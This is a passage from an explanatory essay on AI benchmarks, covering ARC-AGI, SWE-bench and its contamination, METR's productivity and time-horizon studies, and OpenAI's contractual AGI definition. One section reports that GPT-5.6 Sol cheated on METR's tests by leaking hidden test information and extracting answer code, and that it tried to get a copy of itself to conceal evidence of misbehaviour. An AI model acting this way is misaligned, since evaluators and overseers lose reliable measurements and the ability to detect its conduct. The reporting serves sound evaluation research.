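After the first example, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right" or "move red until it touches blue". The second example rules out the first rule, because red moves two cells to the left. So the answer to the test is ". . . R R B .". To find it, the solver must also assume that the two red cells form one object and move together, which people do without being told, even though neither example shows it.

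A program could solve this puzzle by trying a list of operations, if its programmer had included "slide an object until it touches another." In that case, the programmer would have supplied the insight. To make this approach harder, Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks with little overlap and kept 200 of them private.

### The first version and o3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third version, reports that a 2020 ARC contest drew 913 teams and that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet said that their scores rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. Far more training data had improved their performance on ARC very little, as he had intended.

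In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered more than $1 million in prizes. The best system in that year's contest scored 53.5 per cent thanks to test-time training, in which a system keeps learning from each puzzle's examples during the test.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. It was a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training tasks, which the rules allowed. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If the price rose in line with the computing, the expensive setting would have cost about $2,900 for each puzzle, which takes a person about 30 seconds.

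Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". The same day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He predicted that a harder version already in preparation might reduce o3's score to under 30 per cent, while a smart person would still score over 95 per cent.

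### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and uses the same kind of grids. Its tasks need more steps, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. ARC Prize tested them on more than 400 people without special training, who took about five minutes per task. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0 per cent, far below Chollet's ceiling of 30 per cent. That year's contest winner, a team from NVIDIA, reached 24 per cent with a small model trained on many artificial puzzles.

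In July 2026, fourteen months after o3's result, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, from the same month, reported a negligible cost per task on both of the benchmark's first two versions.

ARC Prize thinks that some of this progress came from a new kind of training for the test. By its account, a developer can do this as follows:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles in the style of the public ones.
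2. Have the model solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

The private tasks resemble the public ones, so a model trained on millions of variations of the public tasks may be able to solve the private ones with little new reasoning. ARC Prize believes this happened with both versions, intentionally or not. Its main published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

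This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, which had been public for years, but weak evidence that it had been trained on millions of artificial puzzles. It also doesn't show how much such training contributed to the score. Still, artificial puzzles are a real problem for the benchmark. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. His hand-made puzzles met that condition until models could write and check their own.

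### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but isn't told what they do or how to win and must find out by trying. ARC Prize made only 25 of the games public. These are easier than the private games and mostly work differently, so practising on them should help less with the private ones.

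The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete a level, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4 per cent, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there to save money. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. The best score at launch, 0.50 per cent in the April revision of the paper, therefore doesn't mean that a system won one game in 200.

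ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but an average well below 100 is plausible, since some players never finish and slow players score lower under the formula.

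Soon after launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the human baseline easier for a machine to match. At first the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April it was roughly the median among those who completed the level.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
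| Human check | One of three high-IQ people solved each task | Over 400 untrained people | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Early score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| Later score | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

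### The dispute over the harness

At launch, ARC Prize tested all models with the same short instructions and no tools. It did not count scores from harnesses designed for the benchmark, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a clever harness reflects some of its designers' intelligence.

Its evidence for this policy was less clear than it claimed. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but neither game is among the three it lists as the basis for the harnesses. If the list is complete, the harness produced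 a nearly perfect result on a game its builders hadn't worked with. The harness helped mainly by letting the model search its own record of play, which suggests that poor memory was part of the problem.

OpenAI made a similar argument on 29 July 2026. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, a record when it came out, but the score seemed low for a model that had finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

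OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contained any information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in its own products.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The two scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI's came from the easier public games. The article also reports that Chollet, in reply, still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that the developer reported them and the cost. He acknowledged that this made it harder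 to compare companies fairly.

### One model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write down whatever it wants to remember. Its Provider Adapter harness lets the model use the memory features its own developer built, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (here to the nearest thousand dollars), depending on how much reasoning Astra did:

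| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, because only the model changes. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do in normal customer use. It is arguably also closer to the human test, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

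TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and still reached only 38.3 per cent on easier games, so most of Astra's ability must have come from the model, although the harness let Astra use it.

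Astra still cost about $475 per game in its best Standard run on the 55 games in this test, and $340 per game in its best adapter run. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. On its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize plots scores against cost because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game, so there is no penalty for thinking longer between moves.

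OpenAI and ARC Prize agreed about the test more than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9 per cent score and said that Astra had reached the limit of what the test could measure. It also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In the adapter, Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It admitted that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. An EconoTimes article of 28 October 2026 still gives the September scores.

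### Repair or moving goalposts?

After each success, ARC Prize has denied that the result amounted to AGI and has had a harder test ready. The dates mostly support its claim to be repairing the test, although the pattern can look like moving the goalposts. Chollet already cited early results from ARC-AGI-2 on the day he announced o3's score. ARC Prize held a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in July and August 2025, when the best systems still failed nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. It was therefore working on both replacements before anyone had come close to a perfect score on the version they replaced.

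Chollet had also described the main fix in advance. In 2019 he listed ARC's weaknesses, including that its tasks might overlap too much and that marking answers right or wrong was too crude. He suggested letting the test-taker interact with a task and measuring how much feedback it needed to get reliable results. ARC-AGI-3 does something close to this. ARC-AGI-2 is less clearly a fix, because it made the puzzles harder but kept the format and the large public set. ARC Prize now thinks it failed in the same way as the first version.

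The goalposts reading is better supported by what people said a high score would mean. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally need human-level fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. He called this "highly speculative" and said it might prove "fully incorrect", like the hopes psychologists once had for chess. Models now score 97.5 per cent on that version, but ARC Prize says they still have limited ability in areas they weren't trained for. So either the prediction was wrong or, as ARC Prize believes, training for the test spoiled the test.

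By December 2024 Chollet was describing ARC-AGI as a research tool that had never been a decisive test for AGI. Claims about the third version were bolder again. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the promise in its headline to ARC Prize, and reported Chollet's view that rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI. Six months after the launch, scores had improved about as fast as they could. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress, in line with Chollet's earlier view, but gave no warning that AGI had arrived.

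ARC Prize describes its goal as a "moving target". It wants to measure the gap between AI and people, and it chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A new version will therefore always begin with low AI scores, which show only that its designers could still find such tasks. The series can measure how difficult those tasks are to find. On this view, the standard has always been whatever ordinary people can do without training.

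For the next version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Untrained members of the public can't do recursive self-improvement at all, and few could do much open-ended innovation in a 90-minute session. If ARC Prize required machines to do these things before calling them general, it would be holding them to a higher standard than it has ever set for people.

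### A narrow stand-in

Another objection is that puzzles in a fixed format were never a good proxy for general intelligence, however often new puzzles replace old ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet agreed that his definition left things out. ARC leaves out more, including language, other people and nearly everything a person learns after infancy.

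Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. His evidence that they might was that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. But he had rejected the same inference for chess. If human chess skill shows general ability only because of how people acquire it, the same is true of human skill at grid puzzles, and a machine may acquire either skill differently.

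There are still few results from outside the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 was the first record-holder whose developers could have known the ARC-AGI-3 format while building the model. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that draws the correct grid in the original ARC puzzles has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

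The puzzles were still useful. In 2024, before reasoning models became widely used for programming, the puzzles showed that these models could do something that larger language models alone could not. ARC Prize now credits the first two versions with detecting that change, which is more modest and better supported than Chollet's 2019 claim about what solving ARC would mean.

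## Coding benchmarks and the work of software engineers

Unlike ARC-AGI's puzzles, the tasks in programming benchmarks often come from real work, which ought to bring the target much closer to the aim. The best-known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, consists of problems that programmers reported and fixed in widely used software. In under two and a half years the best scores rose from about 2 per cent to about 80, partly because OpenAI removed many faulty tasks. Several groups have since checked how much of that rise carries over to software engineers' work.

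### How a bug report becomes a test

Programmers keep much of the world's open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a fault in a project writes an *issue* describing it. To propose a fix, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the official version. Pull requests often include new tests, short programs that run the changed code and check what it does.

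Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python and reduced them to 2,294 tasks. The procedure works like this:

1. Keep only pull requests that maintainers merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
2. Restore the code to its state before the change, add the new tests and run them.
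3. Apply the programmer's change and run the tests again. Keep the task if at least one test that failed before now passes.
4. Give a language model the issue and the old code, without the tests, and have it write a *patch*, a list of edits.
5. Run the tests on the patched code. The model gets credit only if all of them pass, including older tests that check whether the patch has broken something else.

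The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. In one issue, a program formatted a heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model found the right place in the code but made the program behave as if the setting were always on, so its change failed a test that turned the setting off.

Jimenez and colleagues chose programming because a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard for current models but have answers that are easy to check. A computer can check code by running tests, so no one has to judge it. They thought progress on the benchmark would be a step towards models that are more "practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They also warned that tests alone couldn't guarantee reliable work, because models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's.

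Ofir Press, who helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench, has since given advice on choosing targets. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), he asks whether a system that solved a benchmark would make anyone more productive, and wants the best models to score between 0.1 and 10 per cent on it at first. His approach is close to that of the Kremer prize for human-powered flight and the opposite of the Loebner Prize's.

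### From 2 to 80 per cent

Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best score in the original paper, 1.96 per cent. It had to write its patch in a single attempt, from files that a simple search had picked out. Later systems were *agents*, models in a harness that lets them look through the code, run programs and revise their work. On an easier selection of the tasks, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the harness.

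OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming able to act autonomously in ways that might be dangerous, so it was concerned that scores might be too low. Some tasks were close to impossible. In one, the issue described a program ignoring an option, but the test passed only if the patch produced a warning with the exact wording the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

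OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. It dropped any task that at least one reviewer found seriously flawed, which removed 68 per cent of them. OpenAI then chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on these, compared with 16 per cent on the original benchmark.

| | Benchmark | Score |
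|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | 20% (best agent) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (best) |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (best) |

The developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, so even a perfect score would mostly reflect success on small jobs.

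### Correct answers marked wrong

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

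The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required details a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so it rejected any solution that used a different name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the issue hadn't mentioned. For example, one pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical program, and the tests covered all three even though the task described only one.

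If those 82 problems were impossible to pass honestly and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent, only slightly above the existing record of 80.9. The easiest way to score higher would be to have information about what the hidden tests required, and some models apparently had it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its private reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but that was missing from the issue, along with the later version of the software that introduced it.

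OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix from only a task's identification code. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing how models did on issues from before that year and issues from that year onward. Most models, though not GPT-4, did about equally well on both.

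OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. This conclusion goes further than its evidence, which shows that models had seen some of the answers but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also had less to lose from discrediting the benchmark than Anthropic, whose models had held the record for most of its history. Still, OpenAI published incriminating examples from its own model, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

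### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the benchmark covers four programming languages instead of one. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and that OpenAI then had AI agents and human engineers examine the flagged tasks separately. A researcher working with the agents judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of all the tasks were broken.

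Some of these tasks again had tests that rejected correct work. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought inadequate checking was the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. Another 24.7 per cent were broken mainly in ways that could make a correct solution fail. If correct solutions always failed on those, nobody could score above 75.3 per cent, but the record was 5 points higher. Models may have gained some of those points by guessing correctly what vague tasks required, but one would also expect such a score if they sometimes had the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes.

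Tests that accept bad work are also common in SWE-bench Verified. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined the results of stricter tests on patches that had passed, using the 30 leading agents on the official leaderboard in September 2026. For the median agent, 17.7 per cent of those patches failed. At that rate, an agent with a score of 78 per cent would lose about 14 points, yet only 3.6 points separated the top ten, down from 19.2 two years earlier. The benchmark can still show that a current agent is far better than one from 2024, but not which of the current leaders is best.

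Dong and colleagues argue that a harder pass mark would soon have the same problem, and prefer tests that measure how well an agent did. On one task about investment portfolios, three models passed every time. One made the program about 11 times faster and the other two only 1.3 times faster, but the official score rated all three equally. Tests like these are a good idea for work with a natural quantity to measure, such as speed, but they wouldn't help much with bug fixes. Dong and colleagues found no such quantity in any of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled.

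### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In practice, a pull request succeeds when a maintainer merges it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this standard with the benchmark's. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

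The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treated that rate as the highest achievable and scaled the results accordingly, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

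The rejections confirmed the warning Jimenez and colleagues gave in 2023. Some were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which matters to people who maintain the code for years. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

METR cautioned that the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers' verdicts also improved with newer models, although perhaps more slowly than the test scores did. The evidence for the slower pace is weak and largely disappears when METR includes only models that were the best of their time. So the benchmark scores exaggerated what the models could do, but the models were improving.

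### Does AI make programmers faster?

Acceptance of a patch still doesn't show whether the tool saved anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR that tested this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 jobs they wanted to do in large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each job whether the developer could use AI.

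The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 per cent. AI had actually increased their time by 19 per cent, though the margin of error was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent. According to METR, the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

The trial fixed the list of jobs in advance, so developers couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into several pull requests. Its weakness is its narrow scope, since the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and the projects had high standards. Becker and colleagues said the result might not hold for other settings or later models. The safest conclusion is that developers' opinions about the effect can be unreliable, since these developers were wrong about its direction even after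 doing the work.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

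METR therefore thinks the real saving was probably larger than it measured. This is plausible, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most, but the first trial is a reason to be wary of those expectations.

### More code, less reading

Companies usually count output instead, because they already have the numbers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company under a "2x mandate", evidently an order to double output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90 per cent of them. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

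If the company judged its mandate by pull requests, its target was a number that AI can raise without anyone getting more done. However, the study found no sign of a collapse in quality, and the share of changes that engineers later had to undo fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, but engineers undo only the faults they notice, and fewer of them were reading the code.

AI developers show a similar pattern in public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations working on AI. By the end of the study period, 17 per cent of the pull requests had traces of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap vanished when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few very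 active people probably caused it. The review rate fell below 30 per cent among contributors the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A release is closer to what users want than a pull request is, because someone has decided to publish it. But a count of releases ignores how much each one contains. The gap could mean that much of the extra code is unimportant, or that deciding what to build and checking that it works now take up more of developers' time.

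These figures cannot replace the trials, because a company that adopts AI may be hiring or changing its products at the same time. But they do show that AI writes a large share of real code, which was not true of the models that solved 2 per cent of SWE-bench.

### Measuring in hours of human work

METR has tried to make the score more meaningful, using a method described in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. METR then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which it calls the model's *50% time horizon*.

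METR gets this number by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. Suppose, for example, that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, and that its time horizon is four hours:

| Time a person needs | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A task length such as "four hours of skilled work" is easier for an employer to interpret than 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which depends on the 500 tasks OpenAI kept. METR can also add longer tasks without starting a new scale.

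But time-horizon estimates are imprecise. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Few employers would be satisfied with work that succeeds half the time, and in the example above the model is 80 per cent reliable only on one-hour tasks. A program can also mark most of the tasks as passed or failed, so the time horizon has the same problem that METR's own maintainers exposed. And when a model can do nearly all the tasks in the set, the estimate depends on a few of the longest ones.

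### When the system games the test

A model can also score well on a benchmark without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) reported finding more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

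This is specification gaming by the system under test, as with the boat in CoastRunners, but it was harder to deal with. METR had to find the cheating in Sol's attempts and then decide what it was worth:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
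| As success | Over 270 hours | |

Counting the cheated attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows because it cheated instead. Counting them as successes treats breaking into the answers as equivalent to days of programming. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this strong. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement.

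METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be right, but METR was using the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

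METR believes that the rate of cheating also depends on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of each task. Clearer rules and better-protected tests might therefore have given a usable result for Sol, but they would help less with a model that hides what it does. OpenAI disclosed to METR that Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned not to get caught.

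## AGI as a contract term and a company milestone

Outside testers can refuse to vouch for a score they don't trust, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Until October 2025, nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable say over any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and could lose rights to its technology once AGI arrived. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would announce AGI too early.

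### From charter to contract

The definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 account by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, gives almost the same definition and cites the Dartmouth conjecture as the field's founding vision. Their definition is closer to Nilsson's employment test than to that conjecture, because it concerns the work a machine can do.

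The definition is also hard to apply, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay. Machines that outperformed people in jobs accounting for 40 per cent of working hours and 60 per cent of wages would count as AGI by pay but not by hours. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that measuring such ability may be impossible without putting the systems to work, which laws or ethical worries could delay.

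OpenAI also put the idea of AGI into a contract, where vagueness can do more harm than in a mission statement. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Reuters suggests that this was probably an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed remote.

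A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. "Only when" states a necessary condition, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the older requirement of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. Willison therefore probably goes too far in asking whether AGI had become whatever earns $100 billion.

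Profits are a better contract term than "most economically valuable work" because accountants can count them. But the reported condition was the *ability* to generate them, so someone would still have had to forecast them. Profits are also a poor guide to general ability. A narrow system for placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a very general one might earn little if rivals sold equally good systems cheaply. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected its first annual profit in 2029.

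The condition did make sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights at least until the technology could repay it, whatever anyone thought about machine intelligence. The two companies were dividing up money, so it would be unfair to judge their clause as a failed scientific test. The problem was that they used the name of the scientific aim for a financial condition.

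### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI sooner. But its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20 per cent, would end with AGI. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

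OpenAI therefore had good reason to declare AGI early, and a panel could block an unjustified declaration. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that the companies disclosed neither the panel's members nor its criteria. Without the criteria, the panel's agreement would show that someone other than OpenAI accepted the claim, but not what they meant by AGI.

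Meanwhile, executives were using the word quite loosely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Late that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters. Nobody seems to have treated this as a declaration under the contract, and OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for his company to claim an AGI milestone. He preferred to look for 10 per cent growth in the world economy. Economists could check that more easily, but growth also depends on much besides AI and would come long after the machines that caused it.

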